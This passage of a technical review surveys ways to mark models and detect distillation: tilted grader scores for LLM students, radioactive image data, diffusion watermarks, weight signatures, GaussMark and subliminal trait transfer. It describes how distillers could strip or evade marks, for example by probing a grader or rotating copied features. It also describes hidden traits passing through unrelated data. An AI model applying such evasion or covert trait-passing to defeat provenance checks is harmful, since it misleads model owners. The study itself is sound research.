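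The tilt can't reverse the order of two answers whose true scores differ by more than ten points, so it decides only between answers that are about equally good. It has a larger effect there than five points out of a hundred would suggest, because the trainer rescales the scores. For every question the student writes sixteen answers, and the trainer subtracts the average from their scores and divides by the standard deviation. If all sixteen deserve 80 and half use double quotes, the scores are 85 and 75, the standard deviation is 5, and the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1. The student then learns only about quotation marks from that question. If half of the answers had scored near 100 and half near 0, the same five points would have counted for about a tenth as much.

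The owner needs no extra software for this. The owner instructs the grading model which side to prefer and to return only the final number. The distiller sees neither the original score nor the preference.

### How far the grades moved the students

Li and colleagues first registered one habit for code and one for mathematics, with the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B as the grader. They compared each marked student with one trained from the same starting point on ordinary grades. The table gives averages over four training runs, in percentage points. The shift is the rise in the share of answers on the registered side, counting only correct answers that show either side.

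| Student | Registered habit | Test questions | Shift | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Double quotes | HumanEval+ | +17.7 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Double quotes | MBPP+ | +33.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Therefore" | GSM8K | +43.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Therefore" | SVAMP | +64.9 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Double quotes | HumanEval+ | +9.8 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Double quotes | MBPP+ | +10.9 | +0.2 |
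| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | "Therefore" | GSM8K | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | "Therefore" | SVAMP | +11.8 | −0.3 |

Every student moved in the intended direction, though by very different amounts. The mark didn't cancel the accuracy students gained from the grading, which was 1.3 to 2.9 points without any mark.

Quotation marks are weak evidence for an accusation, since a distiller could standardise them with a formatting program. For a larger student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Li and colleagues therefore registered four choices of method, such as whether to count cases directly or by inclusion–exclusion, and whether to solve a geometry problem with angles and chords or with coordinates. The grader was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The student trained on one set of programming problems and one set of mathematics problems, and was tested on six other sets. Its use of the registered methods rose by 14.8 to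 19.1 points in code and by 8.9 to 11.6 points in mathematics. In nine pairings of students and graders, each with four habits at once, the average shift ranged from 7.6 to 15.4 points.

For the Qwen3 student, a tilt of ρ = 0.01 gave a shift of 4.2 points, ρ = 0.025 gave 11.5 and ρ = 0.05 gave 15.4. Doubling ρ again to 0.10 added less than two points and began to reduce accuracy.

In all these runs, the marked grades were the student's only reward. In practice, a distiller would probably run the student's programs and check its final answers automatically, use the teacher's grades for the rest, and perhaps average several graders. Li and colleagues didn't test such mixtures, and each addition would weaken the tilt.

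### Telling a marked student from an ordinary one

To test a suspect, the owner asks it up to 500 questions per habit and computes

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, c_i\, \varphi_i$$

where $q_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\varphi_i$ is 0 if the answer shows neither side of the habit. A score of *T* = 0.07 means that in a thousand questions, correct answers on the registered side outnumber those on the other side by 70.

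An ordinary model may happen to like double quotes, so the raw score proves nothing. Li and colleagues compare it with a reference pool of *M* models that never received the marked grades. The p-value comes from the suspect's rank:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{reference models that score at least as high}\}}{1 + M}$$

Each of the two settings, a Llama student and the larger Qwen3 student, had 100 reference models. Half received ordinary grades and half received grades tilted toward four decoy habits. The highest-scoring reference models reached 0.0115 in the Llama setting and 0.0150 in the Qwen3 setting. The eight marked students, four in each setting, scored between 0.066 and 0.083. Forty further models from other families, also trained without the marked grades, stayed below the thresholds, though the highest came fairly close, at 0.0100 and 0.0110. Even with only 400 questions in total,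 the weakest marked student outscored every reference model.

Whether the score identifies one particular owner is less clear. Li and colleagues rescored the same answers under other codes and found that the average fell to zero when two of the four signs changed. But the formula makes that average zero for any student, and a single code can still score above it. If two habits carried most of the signal, a rival whose code agreed on those two and differed on the other two would also get a high score. With one sign changed, the average is half the original score, still well above the threshold, so Li and colleagues require registered codes to differ in at least two places. With four habits, that allows only eight owners.

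### What later training did to the mark

Ordinary further training weakened these marks only slightly. Li and colleagues trained the marked Llama student on general conversations for 1,024 steps, and its shift toward "Therefore" fell from 43.6 to 39.2 points on GSM8K and from 64.9 to 58.4 on SVAMP. The Qwen3 student's preference for certain methods stayed at about 15 points. Reinforcement learning with unmarked grades left the Llama student's shift unchanged and raised the Qwen3 student's to 18.7 points, even though a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the grading. Perhaps the Qwen3 student got better at the methods it already favoured and so earned more reward for using them. These marks lasted far better than the watermark in the green-list students, which vanished from their text after 2,500 steps of training on web pages.

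Deliberate removal worked better. After 2,048 steps of training on examples that showed all the registered habits evenly, the Qwen3 student's shift fell to 7.2 points. Reinforcement learning with the code reversed brought it to 1.8. Both methods require knowing the secret, since making the balanced examples requires the list of habits and reversing the code requires the signs as well.

The secret may not be hard to find, however. The distiller decides what to submit for grading, so it could send the same program twice, once with double quotes and once with single quotes, and look for a ten-point gap in the scores. Repeating this over a few hundred questions would expose any stylistic habit that the distiller thought to test. A preference for coordinate geometry would be harder to detect, because a solution that uses it would differ in many other ways from one that doesn't. Li and colleagues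 didn't try this attack.

### Who has to cooperate, and who pays

Neither method needs the distiller's consent, and both can test a model behind an API. Antidistillation fingerprinting must run inside the teacher's sampling program, so only the company that serves the model can use it, and it works best if the company guesses the student's family correctly. Radioactive Feedback requires only an instruction to the grader, but testing a suspect is harder because the reference models should match it in architecture, training data and amount of training, which only the accused company knows. The forty models from other families suggest that a rough match may be enough, but they were trained on the same problems and with the same recipe as the reference pool. Building the pool for the Llama setting also took about 20 million graded answers.

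The two marks reduce quality for different people. The fingerprint makes the teacher's answers less accurate, with 52% correct at the strength used in the mixed-data test. The tilted grades barely changed the students' accuracy, but Li and colleagues measured only the students. A customer who uses the model to compare programs or mark homework would get grades up to five points off for undisclosed reasons.

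There is little evidence about false alarms for either method, but this matters more for Radioactive Feedback. The p-value for antidistillation fingerprinting follows from the random choice of the key, and the 100 unmarked students only confirmed that the formula holds. Zero false alarms in 100 trials would alone be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

Radioactive Feedback has no such formula, so its false-alarm rate depends entirely on its pool of reference models. With 100 reference models, the p-value can't fall below 1/101, or about 1%, however extreme the suspect's score. An owner who tested fifty innocent companies at that level would have about a 40% chance of accusing at least one. Zero alarms among the forty outside models are compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Those forty were also two groups of twenty, each made up of the same model retrained with different random seeds.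 They are therefore weak evidence of how a model from an unrelated laboratory, which may use quotation marks and write proofs differently, would score.

Drawing the signs at random would remove the need for a pool. The signs would be independent of a suspect's natural habits, so the owner could score the suspect's answers under every possible code and see where the true code ranks. Li and colleagues describe a way to derive the signs from a secret key but used a fixed list in their experiments. With four random signs, the smallest possible p-value would be 1 in 16. With twenty, it would be about one in a million, but the owner would need twenty habits whose two sides both occur naturally on the same problems and lead to equally good answers. Li and colleagues listed 32 candidates for Python code, and they name this requirement as the main constraint on which habits can serve.

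## Marked images: classifiers and image generators

Four years before the Llama experiment, image researchers showed that training data can mark a model. Their first test involved no teacher model. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for the owner of a photo collection to tell whether someone has trained a classifier on it. A classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "golden retriever" or "school bus". An ordinary invisible watermark doesn't work for this, because training keeps only what helps to tell the classes apart. The method therefore gives each class its own mark.

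### A secret direction for each class

A typical classifier first turns an image *x* into a list of *d* numbers called features, written φ(*x*). It also has a list of *d* weights $w_i$ for each class, and it picks the class with the largest product $w_i \cdot \varphi(x)$. The marking works as follows:

1. The owner draws a random direction $u_i$ in the space of features for each class and keeps it secret.
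2. The owner changes the pixels of each image very slightly, so that its features, as a publicly available network computes them, move in the direction of its class.
3. Someone trains a classifier on the images. Training builds $w_i$ largely out of the features of images in class *i*, and these now share a component along $u_i$, so $w_i$ ends up leaning that way.

The test measures the lean by the cosine of the angle between the two:

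$$c(u,w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

If the classifier never trained on marked images, *u* is just a random direction with no relation to *w*. The cosine then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/*d*, and the chance that it reaches a positive value τ is

$$P(c \ge \tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{1-\tau^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *I* is the regularised incomplete beta function. ResNet-18, a small standard classifier, has 512 features, so the standard deviation is 0.044. A cosine of 0.2 would come up by chance about 2.5 times in a million.

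A much smaller lean can be detected when there are many classes. Sablayrolles and colleagues used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. An average cosine of 0.01 is a quarter of a standard deviation for one class but about seven standard deviations for the average over all 1,000. The researchers combined the results for each class using Fisher's method, which the Llama experiment later used for languages.

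A classifier trained from scratch develops its own features, so its fifth feature may not correspond to the fifth feature in the owner's network. The tester therefore runs unmarked images through both networks, fits a linear map from one set of features to the other, and uses it to translate the suspect's weights before taking the cosine.

The table gives the exponent of the p-value for classifiers trained from scratch. The owner made the marks with a ResNet-18. The last column gives the result for a student that imitated the output probabilities of a marked ResNet-18.

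| Marked share of images | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −6.9 | −5.4 | −2.1 | −1.6 |
| 2% | −12.3 | −11.6 | −4.5 | −3.1 |
| 5% | −50.2 | −41.2 | −13.0 | −13.6 |
| 10% | −131.1 | −138.4 | −33.3 | −34.2 |
| 20% | below −150 | below −150 | −106.6 | −137.4 |

Two public classifiers that had never trained on marked images gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, as they should. Marking 1% of the images changed accuracy no more than retraining does.

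When a tester can't get the suspect's weights, the simplest test is to check whether the suspect makes smaller errors on marked images than on unmarked ones. This worked only when at least 20% of the training images were marked. If the suspect returns full probabilities, the tester can instead distill it into a student and look for the lean in the student's weights, which worked with as little as 2% of the training images marked.

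The lean was larger for classes that the classifier often got wrong. This fits the idea that the mark passes because it gives the classifier an extra clue when the picture itself is ambiguous. Sablayrolles and colleagues admit that a trainer who suspected a mark could probably find its direction by analysing the features.

### Diffusion models that lose the mark

An image generator has to reproduce its training images, so it may learn patterns that a classifier would ignore. *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020) found that when a neural network hid fingerprints in training images, generators trained on those images reproduced the fingerprints in their output. Fingerprints hidden by conventional, hand-designed methods did not reappear.

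Many current image generators are diffusion models, which learn to predict the random noise added to training images. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do both the training and the generation on a compressed version of the image, called a "latent". A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses a 512 by 512 pixel image from 786,432 numbers to a latent of 16,384 and converts generated latents back into pixels.

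Dubiński, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *Are Watermarks for Diffusion Models Radioactive?*, trained diffusion models on watermarked images from other diffusion models and found no trace of any watermark they tried. In a fuller study, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, compared five marks:

- Recipe uses a neural network to write a string of bits into the pixels of the teacher's training images.
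- Tree-Ring puts a pattern into the noise from which the teacher starts.
- PRC takes the starting noise from a secret code.
- Stable Signature alters the part of the autoencoder that produces the pixels.
- WIAR, the team's own scheme, applies the green list to autoregressive image models, which generate an image as a sequence of tokens much as a language model generates text.

The table shows how many images the detector flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate, so 1% means no trace at all.

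| Mark | Teacher | Student | Teacher's images | Student's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Pixel diffusion | Pixel diffusion | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Tree-Ring | Latent diffusion | Pixel diffusion | 100% | 80.4% |
| Tree-Ring, PRC, Stable Signature | Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| WIAR | Autoregressive | Same architecture | 90–97% | 29–38% |

The latent students stayed at about 1% even when Meintz and colleagues trained them on a single marked image 800 times over.

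The WIAR figures count single images, so, as with text, a tester who can query the suspect repeatedly would have much stronger evidence.

### Compression, noise and tokens

Meintz and colleagues traced where each mark disappeared. The autoencoder removed the Recipe mark. When they compressed and restored marked images without training anything, detection fell from 100% to 1%, because the autoencoder discards the fine detail that holds the bits. Tree-Ring, PRC and Stable Signature survived compression, so the researchers attribute their loss to the next step, in which training adds noise to the latents and the model learns to remove it. The student learns to restore plausible detail, and a faint pattern presumably matters little for that.

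Pixel diffusion models don't use an autoencoder, but the ones in this study only handled 32 by 32 pixel images. Shrinking the teacher's images to that size removed every mark except Tree-Ring. Images that small would also be of little use to a distiller.

Autoregressive students lose watermarks at a different point, the tokenizer that converts images to tokens. When the researchers converted images generated by RAR, one model family, back into tokens, only about 65% matched the originals. This mismatch weakens the green-list signal even in the teacher's own images. A student from another family has a different tokenizer, so it trains on different tokens, and detection was 1%. Text students didn't have this problem because the tester can recover the teacher's tokens from finished text.

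A developer who marks the latents or tokens directly avoids these losses. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model on latents that already carried a watermark, and the mark in their output was as robust as the one in the training data. So diffusion training doesn't necessarily destroy marks. But a distiller who collects finished images compresses them with an autoencoder of their own choosing, so the model's owner can't control what reaches the student.

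### Marks that get through

Later schemes do transfer to diffusion students, and all of them change every image in the same way. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) marks the output of Infinity, an autoregressive model that writes each image token as a string of 32 bits. Converting an image back into tokens recovers only 2.4% of the original tokens but 77% of their bits, so BitMark applies the green list to bits instead of tokens. The sampler favours a bit that differs from the one before it. Neighbouring bits differ about half the time in unmarked images and 57.6% of the time in marked ones. A single image has several hundred thousand bits, so this small excess is easy to detect.

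Kerner and colleagues then fine-tuned two students on 1,000 marked images. The detector flagged 99.7% of the images from a second Infinity model and 98.9% of those from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the latent model that had lost all the earlier marks. They attribute the high detection rates to the watermark changing every part of the image, from the broad layout to the fine detail.

BitMark also applies the same rule to every image, like a text watermark with *k* = 0, so every training image carries the same pattern. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, averaged 5,000 marked images and got a regular texture that the detector flagged with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻³³. A student that learns this texture therefore learns the watermark. But Müller and colleagues also triggered the detector by adding a similar texture to ordinary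 photographs, so finding the mark in an image is weak evidence that the teacher or a student made it.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *HMARK*, shift features deep inside the model that makes the marked image, which very slightly changes attributes such as a person's apparent age or make-up. Every image with the same secret gets the same shift. They fine-tuned a pixel diffusion model on 10,000 marked faces, and their detector distinguished its images from those of the original model with 98.6% accuracy (chance is 50%). Recipe scored 50.6% in the same test, although it had passed between pixel models in Meintz and colleagues' study. The students in that study were trained from scratch on tiny images, while this model was already trained and made larger images, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. *HMARK* does not test latent diffusion models.

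In *SERUM*, Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026) showed that a mark in the starting noise can pass between latent models. They mix the same secret pattern into the starting noise of every image, where it supplies half the variance, and train a small network to recognise its effect in the finished latent. The student models trained on 5,000 marked images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The detector flagged 52% of the images from a Stable Diffusion 1.4 student trained with LoRA, 77% when training adjusted all the weights, and 97% from a SANA student, which has a different design.

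These percentages need a control, because a student trained on unmarked images may also set off a detector, as the Llama experiment showed for text. The HMARK team ran this control, and their detector flagged about 6% of the student's images. Kociszewski and colleagues set their threshold on ordinary clean images and don't report results for such a student, so part of SANA's 97% could come from SANA's own image style rather than the watermark.

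Surviving the CtrlRegen attack seems to predict fairly well whether a mark will pass to a latent diffusion student. The attack removes watermarks by adding noise to an image's latent and regenerating the picture, much as training does. Stable Signature survived it in about 1% of images and WIAR in 4–18%, and neither passed to a student. BitMark survived a version of the attack in 92% of images and SERUM in over 99%, and both passed. The experiments differ in many details, but an owner could run the attack on a few hundred images to estimate whether a mark will pass before training a student.

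A watermark that passes from one model to the next may not survive another round of training. *Watermark Degradation Across Model Iterations* (2026) followed image watermarks through several rounds of training and generation, combining weak evidence from many images. One watermark stayed clearly detectable even when marked images made up 1% of the training data, while others faded after a limited number of rounds.

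### One teacher with two outputs

Compression, noise and tokenizers all matter because a student inherits a mark only if the mark is part of what it is trained to reproduce. Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, tested this directly by giving one classifier two marks. A distiller can copy a classifier by matching its scores for each class or by matching its features, and some companies sell access to both. The researchers wrote the same secret 64-bit string into both the scores and the features. They added a small coded pattern to the class scores, and trained the teacher so that the average pattern of its features over a fixed set of images encoded the bits.

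To test a suspect model, the owner decodes 64 bits from its output and counts how many match. An unrelated model matches each bit half the time, so 46 or more matches would occur by chance about three times in 10,000.

Karim and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times on photographs in 100 classes. The teacher had one mark in its scores and another in its features. Every student trained to match the scores carried only the first mark, and every student trained to match the features carried only the second. The marks lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1.3 points.

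A distiller can still escape the feature test by rotating the copied features, which preserves the distances between images and therefore most of the features' usefulness. The secret key is defined in the teacher's original coordinates, so it can't undo the rotation by itself. An owner who kept the teacher could perhaps estimate the rotation by comparing the two models' features on the same images, as Sablayrolles and colleagues did for classifiers trained from scratch.

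## Signatures written into the weights

Most of the marks described so far appear in the teacher's outputs, such as tokens, pixels, class scores or grades. A signature in the weights can leave all of these unchanged, because the owner reads it from the suspect's parameter file. This suggests that a student trained on the outputs cannot inherit the signature, and for one kind of signature that can be proved. Other kinds slightly change what the teacher writes, and a trace of them can reach a student.

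### A string of bits in one layer

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the basic scheme for image classifiers. The owner picks a secret string of *T* bits and one layer of the network to hold it. The layer consists of many small filters whose order is arbitrary, so the owner averages over the filters, which leaves a list of *M* numbers, $w_1$ to $w_M$. The key is a table *X* of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, with a row for each bit and a column for each of the *M* numbers. The owner reads bit *j* as follows:

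$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji}\, w_i \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An ordinary network would give random bits, so the owner has to bring the weights into line with the chosen string. Uchida and colleagues do this during training by adding a penalty to the usual error $E_0$:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) - \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{T} \big( b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j) \big), \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\sum_i X_{ji} w_i)}$$

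The penalty is close to zero when every sum has the right sign by a wide margin, and it grows when signs are wrong. Training therefore pushes the weights toward values that encode the string while the network learns its task. This has little effect on accuracy, because a large network can do its task about equally well with many different settings of its weights. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network with a 256-bit signature misclassified 7.97% of test images, compared with 8.04% for one without a signature. Forcing the bits into a finished network without training it further on the photographs raised its error to 10.57%.

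Now take a suspect whose weights have nothing to do with the key. Each sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the sums are independent because the rows of the key are. The number of matching bits then behaves like the number of heads in *T* coin tosses:

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ matches}) = 2^{-T}\sum_{i=m}^{T}\binom{T}{i}$$

The probability that all 256 bits match by chance is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. An unrelated network matches 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Even 176 matching bits would be a one-in-a-billion coincidence, so the owner doesn't need a perfect match. When Uchida and colleagues read a network without a signature, 53.1% of the bits were wrong, so about 120 matched.

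A student trained from scratch should match about 128 bits, just like that unmarked network, because it starts from its own random numbers and nothing in its training refers to the key. Often the owner can't run the test, because a smaller student may have no layer with the *M* numbers that the key requires.

### The argument from equal functions

A student trains only on the teacher's outputs, without access to its weights. If two teachers had identical output probabilities for every prompt, a distiller could not tell which one had produced the training data.

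Two teachers can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by 2, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies by 3. Changing the two weights to 1 and 6 leaves every output the same. In larger networks, two units in the same layer can also swap places, along with all their connections, without affecting the result.

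*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes how to sign a model by reordering or rescaling its weights, which leaves its function unchanged apart from small rounding differences. A company that gives its model to many customers can arrange the weights differently for each one, so that the arrangement identifies the customer. With 32 layers, two reorderings per layer and 16 possible choices (4 bits) for each reordering, the signature has 2 × 32 × 4 = 256 bits.

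Suppose that a distiller trains one student on copy A and another on copy B, with the same prompts, the same random draws and the same starting weights. Rounding aside, the two students end up with identical weights. Any test run on them must give the same result, so no test can reveal which copy was the teacher. In the notation of information theory, if *S* is the signature, *f* the function that the teacher computes and $\theta$ the student's weights, then

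$$I(S;\theta) \le I(S;f) = 0$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. More training data wouldn't help, and neither would a cleverer detector.

The proof has a gap for Uchida's signature. The penalty steers training to a different network, whose predictions differ slightly from those of an unmarked one, and a student could in principle learn those differences. But the key reads particular weights in a particular order, and there is no reason to expect a student that starts from its own random weights to arrange them in the teacher's order. The signature is therefore still very unlikely to be readable in the student, though this has not been proved.

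### Distilling marked networks

Yang, Dang and Chang (2019), in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, tested this on four methods of hiding bits in the weights. The teacher, which classified handwritten digits, had two hidden layers of 1,200 units, and the student had two of 800. They trained the student on the teacher's probabilities and the correct labels for a fifth of the original training images. The table shows how well they could read the signature, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means every bit is right.

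| Where the bits sit | Teacher | Student | Teacher after fine-tuning | Teacher after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last binary digits of the weights | 1.00 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Signs of the weights | 1.00 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with a secret list | 0.99 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Uchida's projection | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Every signature fell to chance level in the student, which classified digits as accurately as the teacher, at 98%. The other columns show that general fragility wasn't the cause. Uchida's signature survived fine-tuning undamaged and lost little when the researchers deleted 40% of the weights.

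The result is right but not very informative, because the student was smaller than the teacher and so couldn't have held the same weights. Yang and colleagues left the weight signatures out of their more detailed distillation runs for that reason. They didn't try the harder case of a student with the teacher's architecture and starting weights. Their only mark that partly survived, at 0.23, was one they had built into the classifier's predictions on ordinary images. A student learns from those predictions, so this fits the argument from equal functions.

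Some papers report that weight signatures withstand distillation, but they use "distillation" to mean something else. In Uchida and colleagues' work, the owner adds a signature to a network while training it on an unmarked network's predictions. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, by Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), the thief copies the marked network and trains the copy further on the original's predictions. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods better resist distillation from a random start. In *SEAL*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) put the signature in the student before training it on a different teacher. Afterward, at most 0.12% of the signature bits read from the weights were wrong. None of these experiments shows a signature passing from a teacher to a new model.

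### A mark in the weights that shows in the text

The argument from equal functions does not apply to a weight-level mark that changes the model's output. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) describes such a mark, which a tester can detect from text alone. The owner adds a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to each of the weights θ in one layer of a finished language model. The list of these random numbers, ξ, is the secret key. The altered model runs as fast as the original and needs no special sampling program.

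To test a text *y* written in reply to a prompt *x*, the owner runs it through the original, unaltered model and computes the gradient of the text's log-probability with respect to θ. The test statistic measures how far this gradient leans toward the key:

$$\psi = \frac{\langle \xi,\, g \rangle}{\sigma \lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The altered model has moved from θ in the direction ξ, so it is slightly more likely than the original to write texts whose gradients point that way. If the writer had no connection to the key, *g* is a fixed direction, and the component of normally distributed noise along any fixed direction is itself normal. ψ therefore follows the standard normal distribution whichever unconnected writer produced the text. A ψ of 5 gives a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. An owner with many texts can add up their gradients before dividing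 by the length of the sum, and the same calculation holds.

A distiller who trains on the altered teacher's text is training on data that depends on ξ, the signature in the teacher's weights. If a student reproduced the altered teacher's probabilities exactly, its text would carry the mark just as strongly, even if its weights were very different from the teacher's. To test for the mark, the owner computes gradients only in their own model and doesn't need access to the student's weights.

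Real students copy their teachers imperfectly, so the mark should weaken. The best evidence on how much comes from *MarkTune*, which strengthens GaussMark by training the altered model further with GaussMark's test statistic as a reward. That mark largely survived in a student with the same size and architecture as its teacher. It is much less clear what a smaller student would absorb from text alone.

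A student also can't learn a watermark that barely appears in the teacher's text. *WoE Wrote It?* confined GaussMark's noise to a few experts in two mixture-of-experts models, so only some tokens passed through altered weights. The test then detected only 46.3% and 38.7% of the marked models' own texts, before any distillation.

### Students that share the teacher's starting weights

A second hard case arises when the teacher and the student were derived from the same model. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can then pick up the teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the teacher is prompted to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned on this data, which never mentions cats, sometimes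 names cats as its favourite animal.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which is that training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why the topic of the data hardly matters. Let the starting weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights $\theta_0 + v$, where *v* is a small change. For a given input, let *J* be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jv*. One training step that reduces the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by $\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J v$, and so

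$$\langle v, \Delta \rangle = \eta\, \lVert Jv \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Whatever the input, the student either moves toward the teacher or doesn't move. It doesn't move when *Jv* = 0, that is, when the change to the teacher's weights doesn't affect the output. Sharing the teacher's starting weights therefore doesn't help a student inherit a signature that consists only of reordered or rescaled weights. But GaussMark's key is a small change to the weights that does affect the output, so the formula predicts that a student with the same starting weights would drift slightly toward it.

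An owner with access to the student's parameter file could look for this drift by subtracting the shared starting weights from the student's and computing the cosine of the angle between the result and ξ. As in the test for marked image classifiers, chance alone gives a cosine near zero. With a million marked weights, the standard deviation of the chance cosine is 0.001, so a cosine of 0.01 would be ten standard deviations from zero. Uchida's test is much less sensitive here because it keeps only the sign of each sum, and a small drift rarely flips a sign.

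No published experiment appears to have tested whether a weight signature passes to a student this way. The nearest result is in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which studied steering vectors, fixed lists of numbers added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. Students picked up their teacher's steering vector even when it was random, and a random vector is much like a secret key. The effect was weaker and less consistent when training adjusted all of the student's weights instead of a small added set. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the gradients of such a teacher's data correlate with its steering vector. That is encouraging for a test like GaussMark's, though they steered the teacher's activity instead of hiding a signature in its weights.

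Researchers also disagree about how much the shared starting weights matter. Tang and colleagues gave small teacher models a preference for one animal, had them write number sequences, and trained students on the sequences. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows the results for the Pythia models with 160 million parameters. The last column covers only the students that beat every control, so the typical effect is smaller than that column shows.

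| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A preference can thus pass between models with different starting weights, but far more weakly. When the student wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities, Tang and colleagues found that transfer was not consistently stronger when teacher and student came from the same model. They also saw transfer when training adjusted all the weights, whereas the research on steering vectors had found it only when training adjusted a small set of added weights.

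However, a favourite animal is a behaviour, and the teacher's outputs can reveal it in ordinary ways. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's first numbers. The random numbers preserved 40–92% of the transfer in the Pythia models and 5–36% in the OLMo models. Much of what passed between the Pythia models was therefore a preference for certain numbers, like the preference a green list creates. This is consistent with the argument from equal functions, which rules out only the transfer of information that never reaches the output.

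Models built on open-weight models often share starting weights. A company might fine-tune a Qwen model and sell access to it, and a rival might train its own copy of the original Qwen model on the fine-tuned model's answers. An outsider who distills Claude or GPT doesn't have the weights those models started from.

### Copies, and copies that someone has altered

Weight signatures work when the suspect model's weights derive from the marked model's. Uchida and colleagues trained a marked network further, on the same photographs or on different ones, and all 256 bits of its signature survived. Deleting 65% of the marked layer's weights caused no errors in the signature, and deleting 80% caused two. Writing a second signature into the same layer did more damage, flipping 30.9% of the first signature's bits in the smallest layer they tried but only 0.4% in the largest. Even in the smallest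 layer, about 177 bits still matched, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion times.

Signatures in language models last about as well. Fernandez and colleagues read theirs without error after fine-tuning a LLaMA model and after deleting half of its weights. When they stored each weight in only three bits, a full reading recovered at least 99.4% of the signature. *LineageMark* (2026) put four users' signatures into one model with 1.3 billion parameters. All four were perfectly readable at eight-bit precision and more than 90% readable at four bits. They also survived five light forms of fine-tuning, but this is a weak test, since three of the five only add trainable prompts or prefixes and leave the original weights unchanged.

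Dai and colleagues hide their signature in how a model represents facts it already knows. For each bit, they choose a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" and shift the model's internal representation of "Paris" toward one of two secret directions, while keeping "France" as the answer. A thief who wants to keep the model's knowledge would tend to keep the signature too. Averaged over signature lengths, fine-tuning left 0.17% of the bits wrong when the owner could read the weights and 1.21% when the owner had only the suspect model's logits for a few chosen tokens. They also report that the signature survives merging, in which someone averages the weights of two models, but they merged the marked model with a fine-tuned version of itself, so both models carried the signature.

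A signature is less likely to survive merging with an unmarked model. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) tested GaussMark on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Detection caught 89% of the model's texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only about 34% after the model was merged in equal parts with another.

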